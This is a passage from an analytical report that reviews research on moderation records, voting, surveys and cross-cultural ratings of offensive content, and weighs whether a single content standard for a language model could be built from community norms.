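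The totals also give a rough estimate of the share of removals that the macro norms explain. About 253 million comments were left up in the 97 subreddits during the first period, and 6.25% of them is nearly 16 million violations. If that was 95% of all violations, moderators removed about 800,000 more. They removed at least about 2.6 million comments in total, so only about three removals in ten were for breaking macro norms. The rest broke local norms, broke norms that depend on the surrounding conversation, or broke no norm at all. A standard made only from the macro norms would not cover most of these removals.

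It is less clear why moderators left so many violations up. One explanation is that volunteers cannot read everything. This fits with two findings: subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer violations left, and moderators removed 35% of comments with pornographic links, which software can easily recognise by their addresses. If this explanation is right, insults stayed up only because no moderator got to them.

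But some moderators must have seen these comments and let them pass. Park and colleagues point out that certain subreddits openly permit things on the macro list, such as vulgar or sexual comments. Violations made up 14.5% of the comments left up in r/politics, compared with 0.9% in r/AskHistorians. Members did not seem very troubled either, since comments that broke a macro norm averaged 7.3 upvotes net of downvotes, compared with 10.3 for comments overall. Tolerance in a few kinds of community explains only part of the violation rate, which fell only to 5.3% when Park and colleagues left out all the political and pornographic subreddits.

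Moderators' priorities may also differ from what the list suggests. In 2016–17 they removed 26% of comments that abused or criticised moderators, but only 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Moderators are perhaps more likely to see a comment about themselves, especially if it addresses them directly, and they may also mind it more. Ranking norms by how often moderators enforce them would suggest that rudeness to moderators matters six times as much on Reddit as misogyny, which would be a poor standard to build into a model.

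A comment's removal is therefore some evidence that it broke a norm, but its survival is hardly any evidence that it was acceptable. This is a problem for a majority policy that relies on moderation records, because such a policy has to count the communities that allow something as well as those that forbid it.

### Filters and disagreements

A removal may not reflect a human judgment, because AutoModerator, a word-searching program that many subreddits use, can remove comments by itself. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could not tell its removals from those made by people, so they treated both alike. If many subreddits use similar word lists, some of the agreement between classifiers could come from similar filters rather than similar human judgments.

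*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) used better records: public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, covering the five years up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The logs list each decision to approve or remove a comment, and who or what made it. Programs made 44% of the 4.3 million decisions. The communities were mostly political or controversial, and were unusual in choosing to publish their logs, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

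About one decision in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which one moderator approved a comment and another removed it. Programs took part in nearly half of these decisions. When a program acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a human moderator typically restored it. One filter caught a comment in which a member called himself "europoor" and recorded it as racist. Another removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren", which was on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics.

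The 2018 data could contain errors like these. That study checked each comment 24 hours after it appeared, so it would have missed any comment that a moderator restored later.

Human moderators also disagreed with one another, and these disputes accounted for just over half of the decisions in disputed cases. Hate speech, harassment and trolling made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while moderators seldom argued about formatting or spam. This complicates the case for macro norms, because communities come closest to unanimity on paper about hate speech and harassment, yet these are among the subjects on which moderators of a single community most often overrule each other. Moderators presumably all agree that hate speech should be removed but disagree about whether a particular comment is hate speech. A language model faces the same question whenever someone asks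 it to write a joke about a nationality.

When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign of greater competence, though it could equally reflect seniority. They also found that nearly 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole discussion under review. Like the replies that the 2018 study excluded, many of these comments provide no evidence of norms for individual comments.

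### The same test on another site

Reddit's sitewide policy may account for some of the agreement between subreddits, so evidence from another site offers a partial check. In *Norm violation in online communities*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020) studied comments on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions. They divided its norms into generic ones, which they expected to find in any online community, and ones specific to the site.

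For the generic norms, the researchers used comments that a program had flagged between 2016 and early 2020 for containing suspicious words. Among the 19,872 they could classify, personal harassment and swearing each made up about a third, other unwelcoming remarks made up most of the rest, and racial abuse made up 2%. Moderators had definitely deleted 28% of the flagged comments, and the people who posted them had deleted another 9%. A further 45% had disappeared for unknown reasons, and 18% were still online.

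Stack Overflow has its own owners and code of conduct, and its moderators also remove insults, which is consistent with the macro norms. However, the sample cannot show how much of the site's moderation concerns abuse, because the program searched for insults.

The second sample gives a better idea of what gets deleted. Cheriyan and colleagues saved comments posted on 2 December 2019 on questions about the programming languages Java and Python, then checked which ones disappeared over about the next two months. Of the 3,221 that did, they classed 84% as no longer needed, such as remarks useful only until someone acted on them. Another 12% expressed gratitude, 2% were apologies and 2% welcomed new members. Only nine were personal harassment. Some of the worst abuse had probably disappeared before the researchers could save it, and commenters may have deleted many of the other comments themselves,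 but most deletion on Stack Overflow still seems to be tidying up.

The two sites therefore appear to share a norm against abuse, and some subreddits also share Stack Overflow's norm against thanks. That second norm makes sense because people search Stack Overflow for answers years after a question is asked, and a page full of thank-yous makes the answer harder to find. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest a similar reason for removing thanks on Reddit, where such comments may matter to two people but add little for everyone else following the discussion. A private conversation with a language model has no such audience, so a user can thank the model and get a polite reply without making anything harder for others to find.

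## What members vote up and say they value

Moderators usually write a subreddit's rules and decide what to remove without asking its other members, so researchers have used surveys and votes to study those members' views. Surveys and votes also provide evidence of what communities want, while rules and removals mostly concern what they forbid. A behaviour standard needs both kinds of evidence, because a model still has to choose a tone and length when nothing is forbidden.

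### What members say

For *Making Online Communities 'Better'*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2021) asked 212 people to describe, in their own words, what they valued in the subreddits they belonged to. The researchers sorted the answers, which covered 627 subreddits, into 29 values under nine headings, including quality of content, engagement and trust. An open question like this shows what comes to mind first, which may not be what matters most. For example, someone who has never experienced harassment on a forum may not think to mention safety.

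The same researchers then ran a much larger survey with fixed questions, reported in *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022). The 2,769 respondents, all Reddit users, could each answer for up to three subreddits. The survey covered nine values: quality of content, variety of content, diversity of people, trust, engagement, inclusion, size, democracy (members' say in moderators' decisions) and safety (the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour). Respondents rated how their subreddit was doing on each value, said whether it should emphasise that value more or less, and ranked all nine by importance.

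The nine values came largely from the first survey, so they were already things many Reddit users wanted. Communities ranked them differently. Communities for particular groups of people, such as r/teenagers, rated the importance of inclusion 1.21 points higher, out of 8, than communities for sharing pictures and videos did. Long-standing communities put 30.1% more importance on trustworthiness than newer ones did.

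Members of the same subreddit also disagreed, most of all about safety. Weld and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between members' answers and their subreddit's mean. For example, if four members rate safety at 2, 4, 8 and 10, the mean is 6 and the average distance is 3. By this measure, members disagreed 47.4% more about safety than about other values. But they were disagreeing about how safe their communities were, not about whether harassment is acceptable. People who receive abuse see more of it than people who don't, and an average rating would hide their experience.

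Compared with the average ordinary member, moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7% less democratic and considered democracy 23.6% less important. Ordinary members apparently want more say in what moderators do, which is another reason to distrust the macro norm against criticising moderators.

Respondents named 2,151 subreddits, but Weld and colleagues excluded any with fewer than 15 responses from their analyses. Even if every respondent had answered for three subreddits, no more than about 440 could have had 15 responses. The researchers also tried to predict a community's values from public data such as its age, number of rules and activity. Their program distinguished communities above the average on a value from those below it with an AUROC of only 0.667, where guessing scores 0.5. A company that wanted its model to adapt to a community would therefore learn only a little from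 such data.

### What a vote records

Survey answers are also vague. Members of two subreddits may both say they value "quality" when one group wants long answers with sources and the other wants quick jokes. Votes, which any Reddit user can cast, are more specific because they apply to actual comments.

However, a comment's score depends on more than what members think of it. An early comment near the top of a busy discussion gets more readers than a late one, and some people upvote whatever others have already upvoted. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. Researchers also usually discard comments that moderators removed, so the remaining votes are mostly on comments that moderators tolerated or never saw.

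### Which styles earn approval

In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) compared different versions of the same comment to separate the effect of style from these other influences. They sampled 50,000 comments from each of 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science or finance. A language model rewrote each comment at five points along a scale, such as very toxic to very supportive, while keeping its content. The other scales covered politeness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length.

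A second program measured how far each rewrite had moved along the scale. A third, trained separately on each subreddit's real votes, predicted the comment's score. In the researchers' example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. Only the formality has changed, so they attribute the three extra points to it. Repeating this for thousands of comments gives a curve of predicted approval against style, which peaks at the style the subreddit likes best.

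Closely related communities had quite different preference curves. r/askscience preferred serious and supportive comments, but r/shittyaskscience, a parody of it, had a weaker preference for support. Some members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and aggressive trading, disliked its culture and founded r/wallstreetbetsnew in 2021. The new forum's preferences became more supportive and less humorous over time, while those of the original moved the other way.

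All the subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, though by different margins. In the politics subreddits, predicted approval was nearly the same for formal and neutral comments and fell steeply as comments became more casual.

Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so these results depend on how accurate the predicted votes are. Given two real comments, the vote predictor picked the one with the higher score 73.9% of the time. People who knew the topics judged about 71% of the rewrites suitable for the subreddit, compared with 91% of the originals. The predictions may be least accurate for the most toxic comments, because few of them survive for a program to learn from.

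Park and colleagues also compared how individual users wrote in different subreddits. People who posted in both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks wrote more politely, supportively and formally in r/stocks, but members of r/wallstreetbets hardly changed their style in its spin-off. Ordinary users therefore already adapt to the forum, roughly as a model would under a conditional standard, at least when they know which forum they are in.

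### What popular comments have in common

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues looked for qualities that popular comments share across communities. They used 80 of the 100 subreddits in which Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found the macro norms. From each they took 100 comments from 2016 and 100 from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label each comment with up to three qualities that might explain its popularity, using the comment before it as context. Human annotators checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 77% of them.

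After merging similar terms, the researchers had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. They called a value macro if it appeared in at least 75% of the subreddits. Only three values met that test in 2016: humour, being relatable and being concise. Only the first two met it in 2022. The threshold is looser than the 96% that Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported for norms, but raising it to 96% would remove only "relatable" in 2022. The 2022 result also depended on the language model, since "concise" remained a macro value when the researchers repeated the work with a Google model.

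None of these values could serve as a fixed limit, and they are doubtful even as defaults. Humour counted as a value in all 80 subreddits in 2016, including r/askscience, which has a rule against jokes. A few jokes among 100 popular comments may have been enough for humour to count.

The sample also contained no unpopular comments. GPT-4o found humour in about half of the popular comments from 2016, but if humour was just as common in unpopular comments, it would not explain why the others were popular. To learn what members reward, researchers have to compare popular and unpopular comments.

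Goyal and colleagues made that comparison for prosocial wording, which they measured with programs that score supportiveness, agreement and politeness. Moderators in an earlier survey had named prosocial behaviour more often than any other quality they wanted to encourage. Yet comments with more prosocial wording were less likely to be popular in 76.3% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016, and in 82% in 2022. The paper describes these as the vast majority of all subreddits, but the percentages leave out subreddits without a significant result. By my count from the paper's figures, about 45 of the 80 subreddits showed this negative relationship in 2016, and 41 did in 2022.

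This result seems to conflict with ValueScope, perhaps because the two studies made different comparisons. Every subreddit in ValueScope preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, but Park and colleagues varied a comment's tone and kept its content, while Goyal and colleagues compared comments that said different things. A forum's members may dislike cruelty and still skip "great point, I agree" and upvote a good joke.

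GPT-4o judged few of the popular comments to be abusive. The researchers had told it to flag any comment that deserved downvotes instead, and it flagged 135 of the 16,000. Of those, 83 (about 0.5% of the sample) contained offensive language or personal attacks. Communities sometimes reward abuse, but these results give no reason to think they usually do.

### Can a program recognise what a community likes?

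A later study, *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), tested how well programs could predict which comments a community would vote up. It used 75,000 comments posted between May 2016 and February 2017 in 15 subreddits, three each on gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half the comments were labelled "high" because they scored in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the other half were labelled "low" because they scored below the 70th percentile.

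Leaving out comments with middling scores makes the task easier than sorting a real discussion. The "low" label is also a poor sign of disapproval, because many comments score low when hardly anyone reads them. Even a program that predicted a community's taste perfectly would therefore not get a perfect score.

The simplest method, which ranked comments by how non-toxic they were, reached an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The result varied between subreddits by about as much as it fell short of 0.5, so I think non-toxicity barely predicts popularity among comments that stayed up. This doesn't show that communities like abuse, since moderators had already removed some of the worst comments. But a model that only avoids giving offence may not write anything people want to read.

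Language models that received only instructions did slightly better. The best result was 0.62, from GPT-4o when it was given a description of the subreddit and the preceding comment. Asking models to reason step by step did not consistently improve results. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and stronger models might do better.

Goyal and colleagues report that the models missed over 80% of the popular comments when given plain instructions. To find out why, they examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o tended to treat short comments as low-effort, mark down swearing that was normal in the subreddit, and dismiss in-jokes as irrelevant. In expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to confuse "desirable" with "sanitised", but they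 did not test this.

The 80% miss rate can't be right for GPT-4o with the plainest prompt. GPT-4o had an F1 of 41%, and a program that finds only 20% of the popular comments can't score above 33%, even with no false alarms. The figure fits GPT-5-mini, which scored 20%. The wording of the task may explain some of the misses. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its subreddit, but half of the comments in the test were, so a sensible forecaster who expected only one in 20 to qualify would say no to nearly everything.

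The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because they rated each comment only high or low. They could not rank two comments with the same rating, and AUROC counts such a tie as half right. The conventional classifiers in the study gave graded scores, so they could rank almost any pair. Some of the gap between the prompted models and the classifiers therefore comes from the form of their answers.

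Training on examples still helped a lot. After training on the subreddits' votes, a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, reached 0.65 from the comment alone and 0.71 when it could also see the subreddit's description and the preceding comment. Most of that gain came from the preceding comment. A reply such as "only on Tuesdays" can be funny or pointless depending on what came before it.

### One classifier or fifteen

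The conventional classifiers produced the result most relevant to a single standard. Goyal and colleagues trained each type once on pooled comments from all 15 subreddits, and again on each subreddit separately.

| Classifier | AUROC, trained on all 15 together | Mean AUROC, trained on each separately |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
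| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Classifiers trained separately for each community did better than those trained on pooled votes in every comparison, and Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence against "one-size-fits-all" models. But for the best classifier the advantage was 0.01, much smaller than the typical variation between subreddits of 0.04. If the 15 communities had little in common, pooling their votes should have reduced performance far more. The table is better evidence that the communities' votes have a lot in common than that each community needs its own model.

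It is less clear what the shared component is. Some qualities, such as clear writing, may appeal to nearly everyone. The pooled classifier may also have identified each comment's community, since a comment about armour in RuneScape reveals its subreddit. In that case it could have learned several local standards. It also trained on up to 60,000 comments, compared with about 4,000 for each separate classifier. With equal amounts of data, separate training might have had a larger advantage.

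Pooling subreddits lowered the F1 of Kim and colleagues' removal classifiers by 0.08, but that of the best VASTU classifier by only 0.02. This suggests that communities differ more over what to remove than over what to reward, the reverse of what I expected. The comparison is only tentative, though, because the two teams used different classifiers and different sets of subreddits.

Communities can also have opposite preferences when the average gap is small. Goyal and colleagues calculated how much each feature of a comment pushed a classifier towards predicting "high" or "low". In the advice subreddits, prosocial language was the strongest sign of a popular comment, with an average push of +0.121. It counted slightly against comments in gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048) and politics (−0.029). The science figure fits poorly with the earlier study, in which r/science was one of the few subreddits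 where prosocial wording greatly improved a comment's chances in 2016.

Writing about oneself followed a similar pattern. Words such as "I" helped comments gain votes in advice subreddits, where people share their own experience, and hurt them in science and question-and-answer subreddits, where readers want more general information. These differences follow the purpose of the conversation, which a language model can often infer from the request. If someone asks how to cope with a debt, the model can tell that they want advice without knowing which community they belong to.

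## How people from different groups and countries rate the same content

Members of different online communities seldom judge the same comment, so it is hard to tell from removals and votes how far the communities agree. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the same items to many people and comparing their ratings. However, the raters usually represent countries or demographic groups rather than particular online communities, so these studies provide only indirect evidence of how far communities agree.

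### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two people give the same answer, but people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters judge ten comments. They agree that four are toxic and four are acceptable, but disagree on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. The expected disagreement is the probability that two of the 20 verdicts (ten "toxic" and ten "acceptable"), picked at random, differ. That is 2 × 10/20 × 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.62. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

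Alpha can also mislead. If two raters agree that nine out of ten comments are toxic but split on the tenth, they agree 90% of the time. But 19 of their 20 verdicts are "toxic", so two verdicts drawn at random from those 20 would differ only 10% of the time. That is as often as the raters do, so alpha is 0. A low alpha may mean that people disagree a lot, or that they gave nearly every item the same verdict and disagreed about the few exceptions.

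### Which harms people rank alike

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users, roughly 200 in each of eight countries. The survey covered the 66 types of harmful content that Jiang had earlier found in platforms' guidelines. Each participant read short scenarios for 33 of these types, such as a post that calls people from a certain country insects. For each scenario, participants named the fine they would impose on the poster and the amount Facebook should spend to remove the content immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts to get a severity score.

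They then ranked the 66 harms in each country and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two countries put the harms in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, so even the least similar pair of rankings had a good deal in common. Jiang and colleagues, however, emphasise the differences and argue against a single set of rules for the whole world.

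The table gives the median rank of the harms in each topic, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Topic | Country that ranked it most severe | Country that ranked it least severe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Financial harm | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
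| Self-harm | Indonesia (23.5) | Vietnam (40.5) |
| Violence | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Spam and abuse of the platform | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

Clickbait ranked last among the harms in six countries and second to last in the other two. Countries differed much more about the harms in the middle of the ranking. Adult sexual activity, sexually explicit language and marijuana sales each had a gap of 43 places between their highest and lowest country rankings. Marijuana sales ranked high in Vietnam and Indonesia but low in Brazil and the United States.

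This pattern arises partly because a harm can rank at the very bottom overall only if nearly every country ranks it near the bottom. Chance also affects rankings more in the middle, where the harms have similar scores. According to Jiang and colleagues' fitted curves, a 10% increase in a harm's severity score would move it up about three places in the United States and about six in India. With only about 100 ratings per harm in each country, errors of that size are likely. A move of 43 places would typically require about a threefold difference in severity, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

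The ranking of the sexualisation of minors moved even further, by 45 places, and Vietnam and Indonesia were among the countries that ranked it lower. Few people would conclude that a model should write such material for users there, because a fixed limit like this one is based on the harm the material causes.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

People may agree about a harm described in general terms but disagree about real examples. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rate how offensive they found English-language social media comments. Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

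Raters agreed little even with others from their own region. Reliability, measured on a chance-corrected scale like alpha's, ranged from 0.09 in the Chinese-influenced countries of East Asia to 0.14 in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Sharing a region helped only slightly, since reliability between regions was 0.09 to 0.11. Davani and colleagues also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values, and reliability ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.18 in another. All these figures would probably be higher for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose half the sample from comments that had tended to divide earlier raters.

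Comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters from the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while most from the other four regions did not, though "most" may mean two people out of three. The researchers measured division by the spread of the regions' majority verdicts, which averaged 0.47 for comments that mentioned social groups. If those verdicts were simply yes or no, tossing a coin for each region would give an average of about 0.46. These comments seem to be borderline almost everywhere, but we can't tell from the spread whether cultures disagree about them or only individuals do.

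Language may also have affected the ratings. Raters had to report good English, but those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said most often that they did not understand a comment (6% of the time, compared with 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa), so some raters elsewhere may have misread comments without realising it. Davani and colleagues also warn against using their results to set platform policies, because the fact that a group calls more things offensive does not by itself mean that it should have different rules.

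### Raters within one country

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating for only 15% of comments.

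That figure exaggerates how much people disagree in general. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more of the kinds of comments that had divided people in a pilot, and when five people choose among five options, unanimity can easily fail because one person picks a neighbouring option. Raters agreed even less on the reasons. When all five found a comment toxic, they chose identical categories, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

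The researchers estimated how each characteristic of a rater changed the odds that the rater would rate a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other characteristics constant.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
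| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

Neither gender nor being conservative rather than liberal made a significant difference to how often people called comments toxic. If a person who is not LGBTQ+ would call 20 comments in 100 toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would call about 29 of them toxic. Despite this difference, the two would agree on most comments.

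Religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters were both stricter than average, but not necessarily about the same comments. Religious raters, for example, were especially likely to label comments as profane. Two groups that flag equal numbers of comments could still want to forbid quite different content.

The raters were also strangers to these forums. They earned a dollar for each batch of 20 comments, which they saw without the surrounding discussion. Kumar and colleagues left "off topic" out of the categories because raters could not have judged it without that context. A regular would know whether an insult was part of a long-running joke, but strangers have to guess, and their guesses differ. Members of one forum might therefore agree more about its comments than these raters did.

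### Is the chatbot's answer safe?

Chatbot conversations are closer to what a behaviour standard has to govern. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation. About 60% of all the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

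A rater's overall verdict on one of the 350 conversations was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, on topics including hate, false claims, political bias and the promotion of brands. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict people's answers, includes an example from the larger set. Someone tells the chatbot that they are fine, and it replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. Some people might find the reply cold towards somebody in distress, while others might not object to it.

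A safety expert also judged each of the 350 conversations, and a panel of five experts checked the verdict. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts also write the guidelines for safety raters, so their views are presumably close to company policy. A policy that followed the majority of ordinary raters would be much more permissive.

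The averages for demographic groups hide further differences within them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race alone made little difference to these ratings. But Asian women reported fewer risks than Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more risks than the men in their groups. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere disagreement from careless answers and badly designed questions.

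### Disagreement inside a targeted group

A company could ask the people a slur targets instead of averaging everyone's ratings. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested how well this works for reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. They studied three slurs, one each for Black people, gay people and women, and collected 100 posts containing each. The 21 raters judged posts containing a slur for their own group. They said whether they would want a moderation program to report each post as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

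Alpha on these two questions ranged from −0.06 to 0.25, while researchers usually regard 0.80 as high. The highest alpha on any question was 0.33, for whether posts used the slur for women in a derogatory way. The −0.06 may understate agreement. It came from posts with the slur for Black people when raters supposed that the author was not Black. If nearly all raters would report nearly every such post, alpha could be close to 0 even though they broadly agreed.

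Simple percentages also show real disagreement. All the raters for a slur agreed on whether a post reclaimed it, and in which sense, in only 3% to 7% of posts. The raters came from professional networks for AI researchers, so they probably had more in common than members of these groups usually do. They were few and unrepresentative, and saw each post without its context. One reader took a post about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

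Chance and colleagues also compared the raters with Perspective, a widely used program from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity and attacks on identity. For the slur for Black people, they compared its attack scores with the share of raters who would report each post. The average gap was 42 percentage points if the author was Black and 14 if not. In effect, the program scored every post as if its author were not Black. It gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40, and it gave a high score to a post that paraphrased a song lyric. For the slur for women, the gap was slightly smaller when raters supposed the author was a woman.

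Telling a model who the author is would solve only part of this problem. The raters already had that information for the reporting questions, and they still disagreed. A community can appear to share a norm even when many of its members disagree with it. In the invented example at the start of this report, each forum had one verdict on each kind of content. If "forbids" meant that 60 members in 100 wanted the content forbidden, a conditional standard that matched the forum's verdict would still go against what the other 40 wanted. Moderators have to decide such questions for a forum to work, even though members may still disagree afterwards.

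### The order of severity and the cut-off

A policy needs a cut-off for removal as well as a ranking of comments, and people who agree on the ranking can disagree on the cut-off. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rank five comments in the same order, from 1 (mildest) to 5 (worst). Ana would remove only comment 5, Ben would remove comments 3 to 5, and Chloe would remove comments 2 to 5. Their rankings correlate perfectly, but all three agree on what to do with only comments 1 and 5.

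The severity survey by Jiang and colleagues can show only how participants ranked content by severity. Participants could enter a fine of zero for content they considered harmless, which might have revealed each person's cut-off. But the fines were hard to compare because people used different currencies and had different ideas of a large fine. The researchers therefore rescaled the answers so that each person's lowest fine became 0 and their highest became 550,000. This made the rankings comparable but removed most of the difference between lenient and strict people.

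Kumar and colleagues did ask participants about removing comments. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. They thought 70% of the comments they did not want to see should not be allowed online. Multiplying the two figures suggests that they would ban only about a quarter of the comments they considered toxic. Thirty per cent of participants would never remove any comment, and one in ten of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

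Perspective's scores put all comments in a single order, so they can be used to test how much cut-offs matter. When Perspective scored a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the raters agreed that it was. Kumar and colleagues kept Perspective's order but gave each person a separate cut-off, which improved accuracy by 86% on average. Giving each demographic group its own cut-off improved it by only 22%. Both figures are relative gains, not accuracy rates. They suggest that differences in cut-offs explain much of the disagreement, and that cut-offs vary widely between individuals in the same group.

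This is fairly good news for a single standard. Where people rank content in the same order of seriousness, a majority policy amounts to using the middle person's cut-off, which is Ben's in the example. A company could also let users choose a stricter or looser setting without rewriting the policy. Such a setting would not be enough for marijuana sales or sexual language, because countries disagree about how serious these are compared with other harms.

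Opinion surveys measure more directly what people think platforms should remove. In autumn 2024, researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the University of Oxford surveyed about 13,500 people in ten countries. According to TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025), 79% thought platforms should remove incitement to violence. The figure was 63% in the United States and 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia. Only 17% would let users post offensive content to criticise particular groups, ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

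Majorities in these countries would therefore probably choose similar broad rules, although people who want incitement removed may disagree about which posts count as incitement. Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. The Conversation reports that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 34 would allow speech that offends minorities, compared with 70% of those over 55.

### What people would let AI produce

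The figures on American age groups come from an October 2024 survey of 33 countries by the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025), which also covered AI. It found majority support for free speech in every country, with averages from 54% to 88% across a range of issues. People were warier of AI, and in every country fewer than half of respondents supported it generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for deepfakes of politicians, which are realistic fake recordings or images, was no higher than 38% anywhere. The think tank's director gives some of the survey's figures in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article published by the American free speech group FIRE.

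These numbers do not show exactly how much stricter people are about AI, because the general average includes easier questions, such as whether people may criticise the government. The questions about offending religion are easier to compare. According to The Conversation, 57% of younger Americans would allow speech that offends religion, whereas fewer than half of Americans of all ages supported AI generating it. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since people can tolerate something without supporting it.

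Views on regulation also differ. The Future of Free Speech found strong support for governments and technology companies restricting generative AI. Larger shares wanted no regulation, or regulation left to the companies, for social media than for AI. In an earlier survey, Skaaning and Krishnarajan found that people in two-thirds of countries preferred social media companies to regulate content without government involvement. People can support restricting AI without having much trust in those who would write the restrictions. In a January 2026 poll by FIRE (2026), 72% of Americans were concerned that laws on AI-generated content could be used to suppress criticism of elected officials.

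If people hold AI to a stricter standard, a policy copied from what forums allow would let a model write things that many forum members would not want it to write. However, answers to general questions about AI tools are weak evidence of how people would judge particular requests. Someone who opposes AI-generated mockery of religion might not mind a model helping a comedian with a sketch about a bishop.

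## Tests of whether software can apply one community's norms in another

If communities share norms, a program that has learned to moderate some of them should moderate unfamiliar ones reasonably well. Researchers have been testing this since 2017. Early tests used programs that had learned only from past moderation decisions, while newer tests give a language model the written rules of the community it is judging. This is closer to what a conditional standard would need, since a customer who runs a forum might paste its rules into the model's instructions.

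### Learning from other communities' decisions

In *The Bag of Communities* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues tried to find abusive posts on a large site without using that site's own moderation records. Their program measured how closely each post resembled the writing in nine other communities on 4chan, Reddit, Voat and MetaFilter. It was right about 75% of the time, and 91% of the time after it had also learned from 100,000 of the site's own moderated posts.

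Much of what counts as abuse therefore carried over from one site to another, but local examples still removed nearly two thirds of the remaining errors. The study also looked only at abuse, and norms against abuse are the ones communities are most likely to share.

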